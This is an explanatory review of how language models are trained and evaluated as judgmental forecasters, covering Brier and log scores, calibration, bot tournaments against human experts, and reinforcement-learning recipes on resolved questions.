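# Training language models to forecast on short-resolving questions, and the bias this produces

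## Forecasting questions, horizons and scoring rules

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by weighing evidence. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, distinguishes it from time-series forecasting, which extrapolates from past numbers. People have long made judgmental forecasts in tournaments and prediction markets, on questions such as who will win an election. Language models now make them too, and researchers train them by rewarding probabilities that score well against the actual outcomes. Calculating the reward requires knowing what happened, so most training questions are about the next few days, weeks or months. Whether the resulting skill extends to the next decade is a separate question, as is how training on short-term questions affects a model's habits.

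### The parts of a question

A forecasting question is about a future event and has a deadline and a stated way of deciding the answer. One example, from the spring 2026 bot tournament of the forecasting platform Metaculus, is "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" The Pentagon had given the AI company Anthropic that label in March (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026). The label allows the US government to exclude a vendor from contracts, and Anthropic went to court over it.

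The event is the label being in force, and the deadline is 1 May 2026. The resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding the answer. Here they depended on two statutes, one covering the Defense Department and the other covering federal agencies more broadly. According to *Anthropic vs USG*, an analysis that one forecaster published on 12 March 2026, the question would resolve No only if the designations under both statutes were blocked. The resolver is whoever makes the official decision, in this case Metaculus, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the resolution as Yes. The horizon is the time between a forecast and the resolution, so it depends on when the forecast is made as well as on the question. It was about 50 days for a forecast made on 12 March and one day for a forecast made on 30 April.

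A question's resolution criteria can be narrower than what people care about. The same forecaster gave a 91% chance that Anthropic would remain shut out of federal business in practice, but the only forecast that could be scored was the 43% chance that the designation would still stand on 1 May.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as an event with a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur, plus a resolution criterion and a period during which forecasts count. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that a forecaster may use only information available before the forecast is made. If news of the outcome reaches a model before it forecasts, which researchers call leakage, its score is a poor measure of forecasting skill.

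A language model can resolve questions in place of a person. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used language models with web access to resolve 1,499 questions. Three copies of one model voted, and a different model was used when they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 answers, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. Some questions are never resolved because their criteria turn out to be ambiguous or the expected data never appear. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament.

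### The Brier score and the log score

Most of the research discussed here concerns yes/no questions. Write p for the probability a forecaster gives to yes, and o for the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the squared difference between them:

Brier score = (p − o)²

It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

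log score = ln(p) if the answer is yes, ln(1 − p) if it is no

Its best value is 0, and it has no worst value. The table applies both scores to three questions from Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Metaculus chose them as examples of large wins for the bots, so they don't show who forecasts better overall.

| Question | Outcome | Forecasters | Chance of yes | Brier score | Log score |
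|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment in China above 18% in August 2024? | Yes | Professionals | 6% | 0.884 | −2.81 |
| | | Bots | 62% | 0.144 | −0.48 |
| Elon Musk at the 2025 Super Bowl? | No | Professionals | 78% | 0.608 | −1.51 |
| | | Bots | 20% | 0.040 | −0.22 |
| A Metaculus bot in the top 100 of an early 2025 tournament? | Yes | Professionals | 0.7% | 0.986 | −4.96 |
| | | Bots | 81% | 0.036 | −0.21 |

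The professionals were badly wrong on the first question and even more confidently wrong on the third. Their Brier score is only slightly worse on the third, because 0.884 is already close to the maximum. Their log score is much worse, and would keep worsening without limit as the probability they gave to the actual outcome approached zero.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score this takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the true chance of yes is q. With probability q the loss is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p². The expected loss is therefore

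q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right comes from the event's own uncertainty and does not depend on the forecast. The first term is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the only best one. For the log score, the expected value is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and since the curve bends downward everywhere, that point is the maximum.

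A small change can make a proper scoring rule improper. If the loss were the plain distance between p and o, without the square, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 70% and only 0.30 from reporting 100%, and would learn to exaggerate. Counting right and wrong calls is no better. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 count as the same yes/no prediction despite their very different confidence.

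Two proper scores can treat the same errors differently. If the true chance is 70%, reporting 90% and reporting 50% each add 0.04 to the expected Brier loss. Under the log score, reporting 90% adds about 0.15 and reporting 50% adds about 0.08. The log score's penalty is also unlimited, so a single forecast of 0% on something that happens would produce an infinite loss. Programmers therefore set a floor on the probabilities, and Ye and colleagues note that the log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper.

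A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for honestly reporting the probability it believes given its evidence, but does not by itself improve that evidence. Ye and colleagues therefore split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by available evidence that the forecaster did not find, and a reporting gap, the difference between the probability its evidence supports and the one it reports.

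### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A calibrated forecaster can still have no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

If 20 of 100 questions resolve yes, a model that answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, even though its answers don't distinguish one question from another. In Metaculus' bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes/no questions also resolved yes, so a forecaster who knew only this base rate (the share of comparable questions that resolve yes) could have scored 0.16 on them.

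In the next example, two models sort the questions the same way. Both rate 20 as likely, of which 14 resolve yes, and the other 80 as unlikely, of which 6 resolve yes.

| Model | Forecast on the 20 likely questions | Forecast on the other 80 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20% | 20% | Yes | 0.160 |
| Sorting, calibrated | 70% | 7.5% | Yes | 0.098 |
| Sorting, overconfident | 95% | 1% | No | 0.113 |

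The overconfident model has poor calibration and still beats the constant one by a wide margin. A good Brier score can therefore come from knowing a lot or from knowing the base rate, and a bad one from ignorance or from misplaced confidence. To tell these apart, researchers break the score into parts. Bosse and colleagues group forecasts of similar size into bins and use the formula

Brier = calibration error − refinement + ō(1 − ō)

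where ō is the base rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts in a bin and how often the events in that bin happened. Refinement measures discrimination: it is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency of yes and the overall base rate, so it is zero for a constant forecast. The last term depends only on the questions. The split goes back to Murphy in 1973, whose name for the refinement term, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), was "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) extends the division into calibration and refinement to every proper score, including the log score.

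On the questions Bosse and colleagues generated, the base rate was about 29%, so a constant forecast at that level would have had a Brier score of roughly 0.207. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018, but it discriminated less well (0.067 against 0.076) and had a worse Brier score (0.155 against 0.149). *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that calibration is harder to achieve when predictions are more informative. A forecaster can make calibration easier by moving toward the base rate, but the forecasts then carry less information. Any Brier score should therefore be reported alongside the constant forecast's score.

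### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to each question, which differ because its text generation is partly random. A program gives each answer a numerical reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-rewarded answers, and the reasoning that led to them, more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while in forecasting it is usually a proper score, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed, computed once the question has resolved. Many forecasting projects use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.

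One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. Levy uses the example of a die. The correct chance of rolling a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, an answer of 100% gets the highest reward. Its Brier loss on that roll is 0, while the loss for the correct answer is 0.69. Over many rolls, the correct answer does better, with an average loss of 0.14 compared with 0.83 for the answer of 100%.

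Real forecasts differ by much less than that. Suppose events each have a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The first forecaster leads by only 0.01 Brier points per question on average, and scores worse than the second on three questions in ten. It takes about 340 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far luck alone could move it. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting "an especially sample-hungry capability" for this reason.

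### Many answers soon, or answers that matter later

Training and testing need many resolved questions, and developers do not want to wait years for them. Bosse and colleagues list timely resolution among the primary qualities of a good question and a variety of horizons among the secondary ones. They wrote their questions around the start of October 2025 and had all of them resolve by 31 December. Metaculus (2026) runs two-week tournaments, each with about 60 automatically written questions, to give bot makers fast feedback.

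Strategic decisions often depend on forecasts over longer horizons. A government deciding whether to build nuclear power stations needs to know how much electricity the country will use in 2045. In September 2024, Metaculus (2024) opened a question, scheduled to resolve in May 2034, on when an AI will be among the best forecasters on its platform. In May 2025, Good Judgment Open posted two questions on the same day: *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2025?* and *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2027?* The same kind of company press release resolves both, but the platform scores forecasts only on the first and tells participants that forecasts on the second "will not be scored."

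Using old questions only partly avoids the wait for questions to resolve. A language model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, so researchers can ask it about events that took place after that date and grade its answers immediately. But a question that opened after the cutoff and has already resolved cannot have a horizon longer than the time since the cutoff, which is usually a matter of months for a recent model. Ye and colleagues, for example, started from a model released on 28 July 2025 and trained it on forecasts dated between 1 August 2025 and 28 February 2026, a seven-month window too short for a ten-year question to open and resolve.

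## Forecasting-bot tournaments and what they measure

Two ongoing public contests, Metaculus' FutureEval and the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, compare language models with expert human forecasters on questions that are still open. By mid-2026 the best systems in both scored about as well as the experts. These results mostly concern events a few weeks or months ahead, and few of the systems are known to use a model that the entrant trained to forecast.

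### How FutureEval works

A forecasting bot is a program that looks up news about a question, passes the news to one or more language models and submits a probability without human help. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part in FutureEval. Outside makers ran 111 of them and competed for $50,000. Metaculus ran the rest for comparison, giving them all the same prompt of about 30 lines and varying mainly the language model. Seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists, and the other three were the companies Mantic, Preseen and Cassi.

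Of the season's questions, 56% were yes/no, 31% asked for a number and 13% offered several options. Metaculus opened one every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later, so a bot never had to update a forecast as news came in. The tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026 and its 297 scored questions resolved between January and May, so every horizon was under five months. Some were much shorter, such as the horizon of at most 67 days for a question on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The four earlier tournaments that included a human team, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, used questions that resolved within the quarter.

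The human team is ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They answer a random sample of the bots' questions, which in spring 2026 was 99 questions. They have three days for each question and can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of those three days and cannot see what the Pros wrote.

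Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. A bot therefore cannot get onto the team by being lucky on the shared questions. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The two teams are then compared with this formula, where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the human team gave to it:

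head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

The bot team's score against the Pros is its log score minus theirs, multiplied by 100. If the bots gave 60% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave 70%, the bots score about −15 on that question. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

### The shrinking gap between bots and professionals

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score for each season in which Pros took part:

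| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less.

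The Pros were ahead in all six seasons, but their summer lead of 0.26 points was small enough for luck to explain. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The lead and the p-value together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the table. The result is compatible with a true lead of six points for the Pros, and almost as compatible with a six-point lead for the bots.

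The summer result is not significant, but its interval excludes a deficit as large as those of early 2025. The intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 do not overlap, so the bots' improvement over that year is unlikely to be due to chance. The change from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer has a p-value of 0.784, so it is not good evidence of further progress. Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie. Judging by the spread of the spring scores, a lead of 1.25 points would need about 850 shared questions to reach twice its standard error, and there were 99.

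The spring average also hides differences between questions. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead by 3.47 points on numeric questions and behind by 2.51 on yes/no questions. They were behind by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, though there were only nine of those.

The bot team that nearly matched the Pros combined only the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08 against the Pros. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, down from nine in the spring.

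### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for people, but they cannot win prizes. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win the Nepali elections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Metaculus releases new questions weekly, and the fall 2026 season lasts about four months, from 28 August to 1 January.

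People took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. Although de Neufville works with Preseen, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes these results as closer to exhibition results than to those of strict head-to-head contests. Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and with many bots entered, one may place high by chance.

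A Cup ranking also depends heavily on who is counted. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of its own simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But many entrants answer only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

### ForecastBench and the finding of likely parity

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have forecast unusually accurately in tournaments. Its yes/no questions are of two types, dataset questions and market questions. A program writes the dataset questions from fixed templates and regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasters do better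 on dataset questions if they look up many numbers and work out base rates, which language models do quickly. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

A system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically about ten days after it submits forecasts. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. Its first preliminary score therefore reflects only about ten days of outcomes, and its first main score only 50 days, even if it also answered longer-running questions.

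In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest among the AI entries, followed by submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data could not reject equal accuracy between these systems and the superforecasters, with one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

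This came slightly earlier than expected. In October 2025, the Institute had used a linear extrapolation of model scores to project parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

As with FutureEval, failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautions that the confidence intervals of many submissions overlap substantially, and that the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The models have since answered questions that the superforecasters never saw, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

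Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly criticizes the age of the human forecasts. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI. It says the human score has not been updated since July 2024, while the AI systems compared with it keep improving. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project's randomized trials, teams consistently outperformed individuals.

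Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The Institute's examples of market questions include "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?" and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases can settle both, so Good Judgment regards them as effectively dataset questions. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which data are sparse. A further objection is that a system shown market prices may be copying them.

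FutureEval avoids some of these problems. Its Pros make new forecasts every season and see one another's reasoning, and the gap between them and the bots has also become too small to distinguish from zero. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that people still led by a large margin, which fits the tournaments up to Q2 2025 but not the two seasons of 2026. The old human baseline is therefore unlikely to fully explain the parity finding. FutureEval does not answer the other objections, though. Its forecasters cannot revise their answers over the following weeks, and Metaculus's staff write the questions instead of collecting them from decision-makers. Good Judgment notes that the short horizons limit what can be concluded from the results.

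Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also points to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decision of September 2025, when superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market stayed in the low 90s. Both correctly favored a cut, and their Brier scores differ by less than 0.01.

### How many of the bots were trained to forecast

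Bot makers can improve a bot without changing its language model by adding better searches, having the model examine a question in several steps, or combining several answers. The code that does this is called scaffolding. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example by rewarding it for accurate forecasts on resolved questions. Contest results measure the whole system, so they do not show which of these methods contributed.

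According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, relied on research and scaffolding. It ran several news searches in parallel, took screenshots of the web pages that would determine how each question resolved, sent everything to commercial models and combined multiple runs. Cassi's entry in ForecastBench breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on each, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. ForecastBench also allows fine-tuned models on its main leaderboard.

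Metaculus surveys bot makers after its tournaments, and few report using fine-tuning. Of thirteen bots that scored above average in the Q4 2024 tournament and whose makers replied, one had used fine-tuning. In Q2 2025, Metaculus received 19 completed surveys from prize winners. Three makers had used fine-tuning during development, and only one used a fine-tuned model to make forecasts.

In the later surveys, makers also relied on the strongest general-purpose models. In fall 2025, 34 of 39 respondents used one. After the spring 2026 season, all ten of the best-placed respondents said they used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* collected lessons from 37 makers that season, mostly about finding good information, combining forecasts and avoiding bugs. The samples are small and the answers are self-reported. Bot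 makers also could not tell Metaculus whether OpenAI and other developers had included forecasting in their models' original training. One maker believed the labs had not, and were concentrating on coding and office work.

Scaffolding and better general models can account for large gains by themselves. In fall 2025 the top five bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot using the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points per question, on a scale that compares each bot with its competitors. Metaculus equates this with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher setting, which lets a model work longer before answering.

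Some entrants train their own models. Torchcast, whose three submissions led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July 2026, told the Institute that it combines models it trained with commercial ones. It did not say how much the trained models contribute. Mantic has fine-tuned an open model on forecasting questions and tested it as one of four models in an ensemble, but as of May 2026 that ensemble had not competed live. The training may therefore have played no part in Mantic's high placings in Metaculus tournaments.

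*Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a bot that competed in one of Metaculus's short tournaments in autumn 2025. Its maker trained OpenAI's o4-mini further with reinforcement learning and placed it in a system of several cooperating agents. The bot did worse overall than a simpler baseline. It did better on questions asking for a number, averaging 14.59 points against the baseline's 9.25, but worse on yes/no questions, averaging −0.7 against 2.4 (random guessing earns zero). The sample was small, and because the maker changed both the training and the scaffolding, neither difference can be attributed to the training alone.

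## How a language model is trained on resolved questions

Training experiments show more clearly than tournaments how much training improves a model's forecasts. Researchers score the model, train it on questions whose outcomes they already know, and score it again on later questions.

Before reinforcement learning starts, researchers collect questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and save a snapshot of the news available on each forecast date. The model then makes several forecasts for each question, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights according to the forecasts' scores.

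### Collecting questions and freezing the news

*Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to a training service. One of its questions, which resolved No, is whether Real Madrid would beat Paris Saint-Germain in July 2025. The prompt gives a forecast time (midday on 8 July), the market's closing time 33 hours later, the resolution criteria, and summaries of six articles about the clubs and the competition. The model has to answer with a number between 0 and 1. Thinking Machines leaves out the market price, which the model could otherwise copy.

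The recipe uses 869 events from prediction markets, where people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. One event can supply several questions, such as whether either team will win or the game will end in a tie, for a total of 5,232 questions. Events that closed before 20 October 2025 are used for training, and events that first appeared on or after that date are used for testing. The recipe excludes the 49 events that were open across the boundary. With a random split, the model could learn an event's outcome in training and then be tested on an earlier question whose answer that outcome reveals.

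*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 written by a language model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used only generated questions. A language model was given the news up to a certain date and wrote questions about what would happen next. A second model, with access to later news, determined the answers.

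In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model read an article about an event and write a question that the article answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. They generated 744,963 candidate questions from about 248,000 articles and kept 52,183 after filtering. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, reports that training without this filtering made the models worse.

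The model must also receive only information that a forecaster could have read on the forecast date. A live web search does not guarantee this, because publishers update articles and search engines change rankings. Chandak and colleagues therefore use a stored news archive and supply only articles from at least a month before the resolution date. Mantic ran its search agents once for each question and saved the results as a fixed prompt, as it describes in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines.

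### Scoring several forecasts of one question

The model answers the same prompt several times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. Both Turtel projects sampled 4 answers per question, Mantic 8, Ye and colleagues 16, and the Thinking Machines recipe 32.

Most of these projects use the Brier score with its sign reversed as the reward. *Future-as-Label* uses the log score and limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Mantic tried both and found training more stable with the Brier score, possibly because its losses are bounded. Both scores are proper, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) points out that they can affect a model's learning differently when samples are limited.

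The reward also has to discourage unusable answers. In their 2025 experiments, Turtel and colleagues gave the worst possible score to any answer without a readable probability. Some of their models still began to produce gibberish or switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so the researchers added penalties for both in the run on the larger dataset.

### From scores to an updated model

GRPO converts the rewards into advantages, which determine how strongly the training procedure encourages or discourages each answer. Suppose the model gives G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G. Write r̄ for their average and σ for their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average. The original version of GRPO divides by σ:

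Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

The version that most forecasting projects use leaves the division out:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Suppose a model gave Real Madrid a 20%, 30%, 40% and 70% chance in four answers. Since the question resolved No, the reward for a forecast p is −p². The four rewards have an average of −0.195 and a standard deviation of 0.176.

| Forecast | Reward | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
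|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.155 | +0.88 |
| 30% | −0.09 | +0.105 | +0.60 |
| 40% | −0.16 | +0.035 | +0.20 |
| 70% | −0.49 | −0.295 | −1.68 |

The training procedure makes the first three answers more likely and the last one less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The 40% forecast gets a small positive advantage because it scored above the group's average. Every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so a good argument in the 70% answer becomes less likely along with the bad ones. Xu and colleagues describe this as weak credit assignment, because the outcome gives little information about which reasoning steps helped.

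If Real Madrid had won, the same four forecasts would have had advantages of −0.245, −0.095, +0.035 and +0.305 without division, and the model would have moved toward 70%. If the model trains on many similar questions and 30% of them resolve yes, the average advantages are +0.035, +0.045, +0.035 and −0.115, so the 30% forecast is reinforced most strongly. In this way, a model can learn probabilities from outcomes that are only yes or no. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average makes the expected update smaller, by a quarter when there are four forecasts, but doesn't change its direction.

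Dividing by σ removes the difference between large and small errors. If the four forecasts had been 28%, 30%, 32% and 34%, their advantages would have ranged from +0.018 to −0.019 without division, but from +1.31 to −1.37 with it, as though the model had made serious mistakes. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division pushes models toward overconfidence, which is why most of the projects described here omit it.

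The best model in the 2025 Turtel paper used ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. Turtel and colleagues also showed the model each question only once and in date order, because repeated questions led it to memorize outcomes. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between date order and random order. The Thinking Machines recipe goes through its 1,024 training questions twice, but most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

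### The earlier method of imitating good forecasts

Before reinforcement learning became common in this field, researchers trained models to imitate forecasts that had turned out well. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to produce 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning. They kept only the forecasts with better Brier scores than the human crowd's on the forecasting platform, then fine-tuned GPT-4 to reproduce them.

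Selecting forecasts by outcome favors those that were overconfident and happened to be right. The researchers therefore discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast before training. This left 13,253 examples, of which they could afford to use only the most recent 6,000.

Suppose the crowd in the football example had given Real Madrid a 38% chance. The method would have kept only the 30% forecast and changed it to 34%. It would have dropped the 20% forecast because it was too far from the crowd's, and the other two because they scored worse than the crowd's. The model would have learned nothing from the 70% forecast, whereas GRPO makes such an answer less likely. GRPO also needs no human forecasts, so researchers can use it on generated questions that no crowd has answered.

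Halawi and colleagues' complete system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.186 when they used only GPT-4 without fine-tuning and 0.149 for the crowd. Removing the news as well worsened the score to 0.206. Finding relevant articles therefore improved the forecasts nearly three times as much as fine-tuning did.

### How much accuracy training has added

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions dated after all of the training questions had resolved:

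| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 |
| Trained with GRPO without division | 0.192 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

Both trained models clearly improved on the starting model. Their leads over o1, a much larger reasoning model, were smaller. The lead was statistically significant for the combined ReMax forecasts but not for the GRPO model, whose lead was slightly smaller. The market outperformed every model by a wide margin.

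The trained model's forecasts still contained some information that the market price lacked. Turtel and colleagues simulated betting on one share in every question, buying whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast and paying an extra cent per trade for costs. The bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market had priced between 40% and 60%.

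*Future-as-Label* shows a larger improvement. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 generated questions. They tested it on 293 questions from a different source, written by people for Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. This was a larger gain than they got by combining seven forecasts from the untrained model, which scored 0.239, or by using a version with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

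The starting score, however, was barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Calibration error fell by about half, from 0.218 to 0.104, so part of the improvement came from stating better probabilities and not necessarily from understanding events better. If about 23% of the questions had resolved yes, answering 23% every time would have matched the trained model's score.

For comparison, the Thinking Machines recipe includes a constant forecast that always answers with the training questions' base rate, which gets a Brier score of 0.229 on the test questions. Qwen3.8-27B, a later and slightly smaller model in the same series, already beat that score before training and improved from 0.200 to 0.171. GLM-5.3 also started ahead and improved from 0.205 to 0.153. The share of questions on which GLM-5.3 favored the correct side rose from 72.5% to 78.3%, so training improved more than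 just its calibration. GLM-5.3 lost most of its early improvement between steps 16 and 48 before recovering.

Mantic started from a stronger system. It trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen before a given date. The model describes several scenarios, each with its own range of possible dates for the event, and a program combines them into a probability. Mantic tested it on questions from Metaculus' tournament for the second quarter of 2025, using Metaculus' baseline score. If b is the probability given to what actually happened, then

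baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ b)

A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model at the time of the tests. The probability the model typically gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the base rate of the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

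Mantic also trained the model without the saved research or the scenario tool. This version gained only 3 points and never reached the score that the model with both had before training. As in the work of Halawi and colleagues, good information improved the forecasts more than training did, and here it also made the training more effective.

Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions whose answer is a name or a place, which is harder to guess than yes or no. Bad reasoning about a yes/no question has a good chance of producing the right answer, and GRPO then reinforces that reasoning. Their model gives an answer with a probability, and another model checks whether the answer is correct.

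OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained with a reward that combined a version of the Brier score, adapted to open-ended answers, with a bonus for correct answers. The bonus was added because the score alone led the model to answer "Unknown" too often. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better adapted Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which had not received this training, though several larger models named the correct answer more often.

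Training on one type of question did little to improve forecasts on the other. In a smaller experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 20,000 questions asking for a name or place and another on 20,000 yes/no questions. The first copy's accuracy on name-or-place questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, but it did not improve on yes/no questions from Metaculus. The second improved on the Metaculus questions but hardly at all on name-or-place questions. They therefore trained the final OpenForecaster on both types.

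### Training the search for evidence

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the articles before training began, so the model learned only how to use them. Ye and colleagues built AlphaBet, in which the model also learns to search. At each forecast date, the model can query a news archive, read full articles and run short programs. The archive returns nothing published after that date. GRPO trains the model's search queries as well as its reasoning and forecast.

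AlphaBet makes several forecasts of the same event on different dates, with more news available each time. Its training data covers 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events. Training scores every forecast against the event's outcome but compares it only with the model's other forecasts of that event from the same date, so a forecast made with little news is never compared with one made when the result was nearly known.

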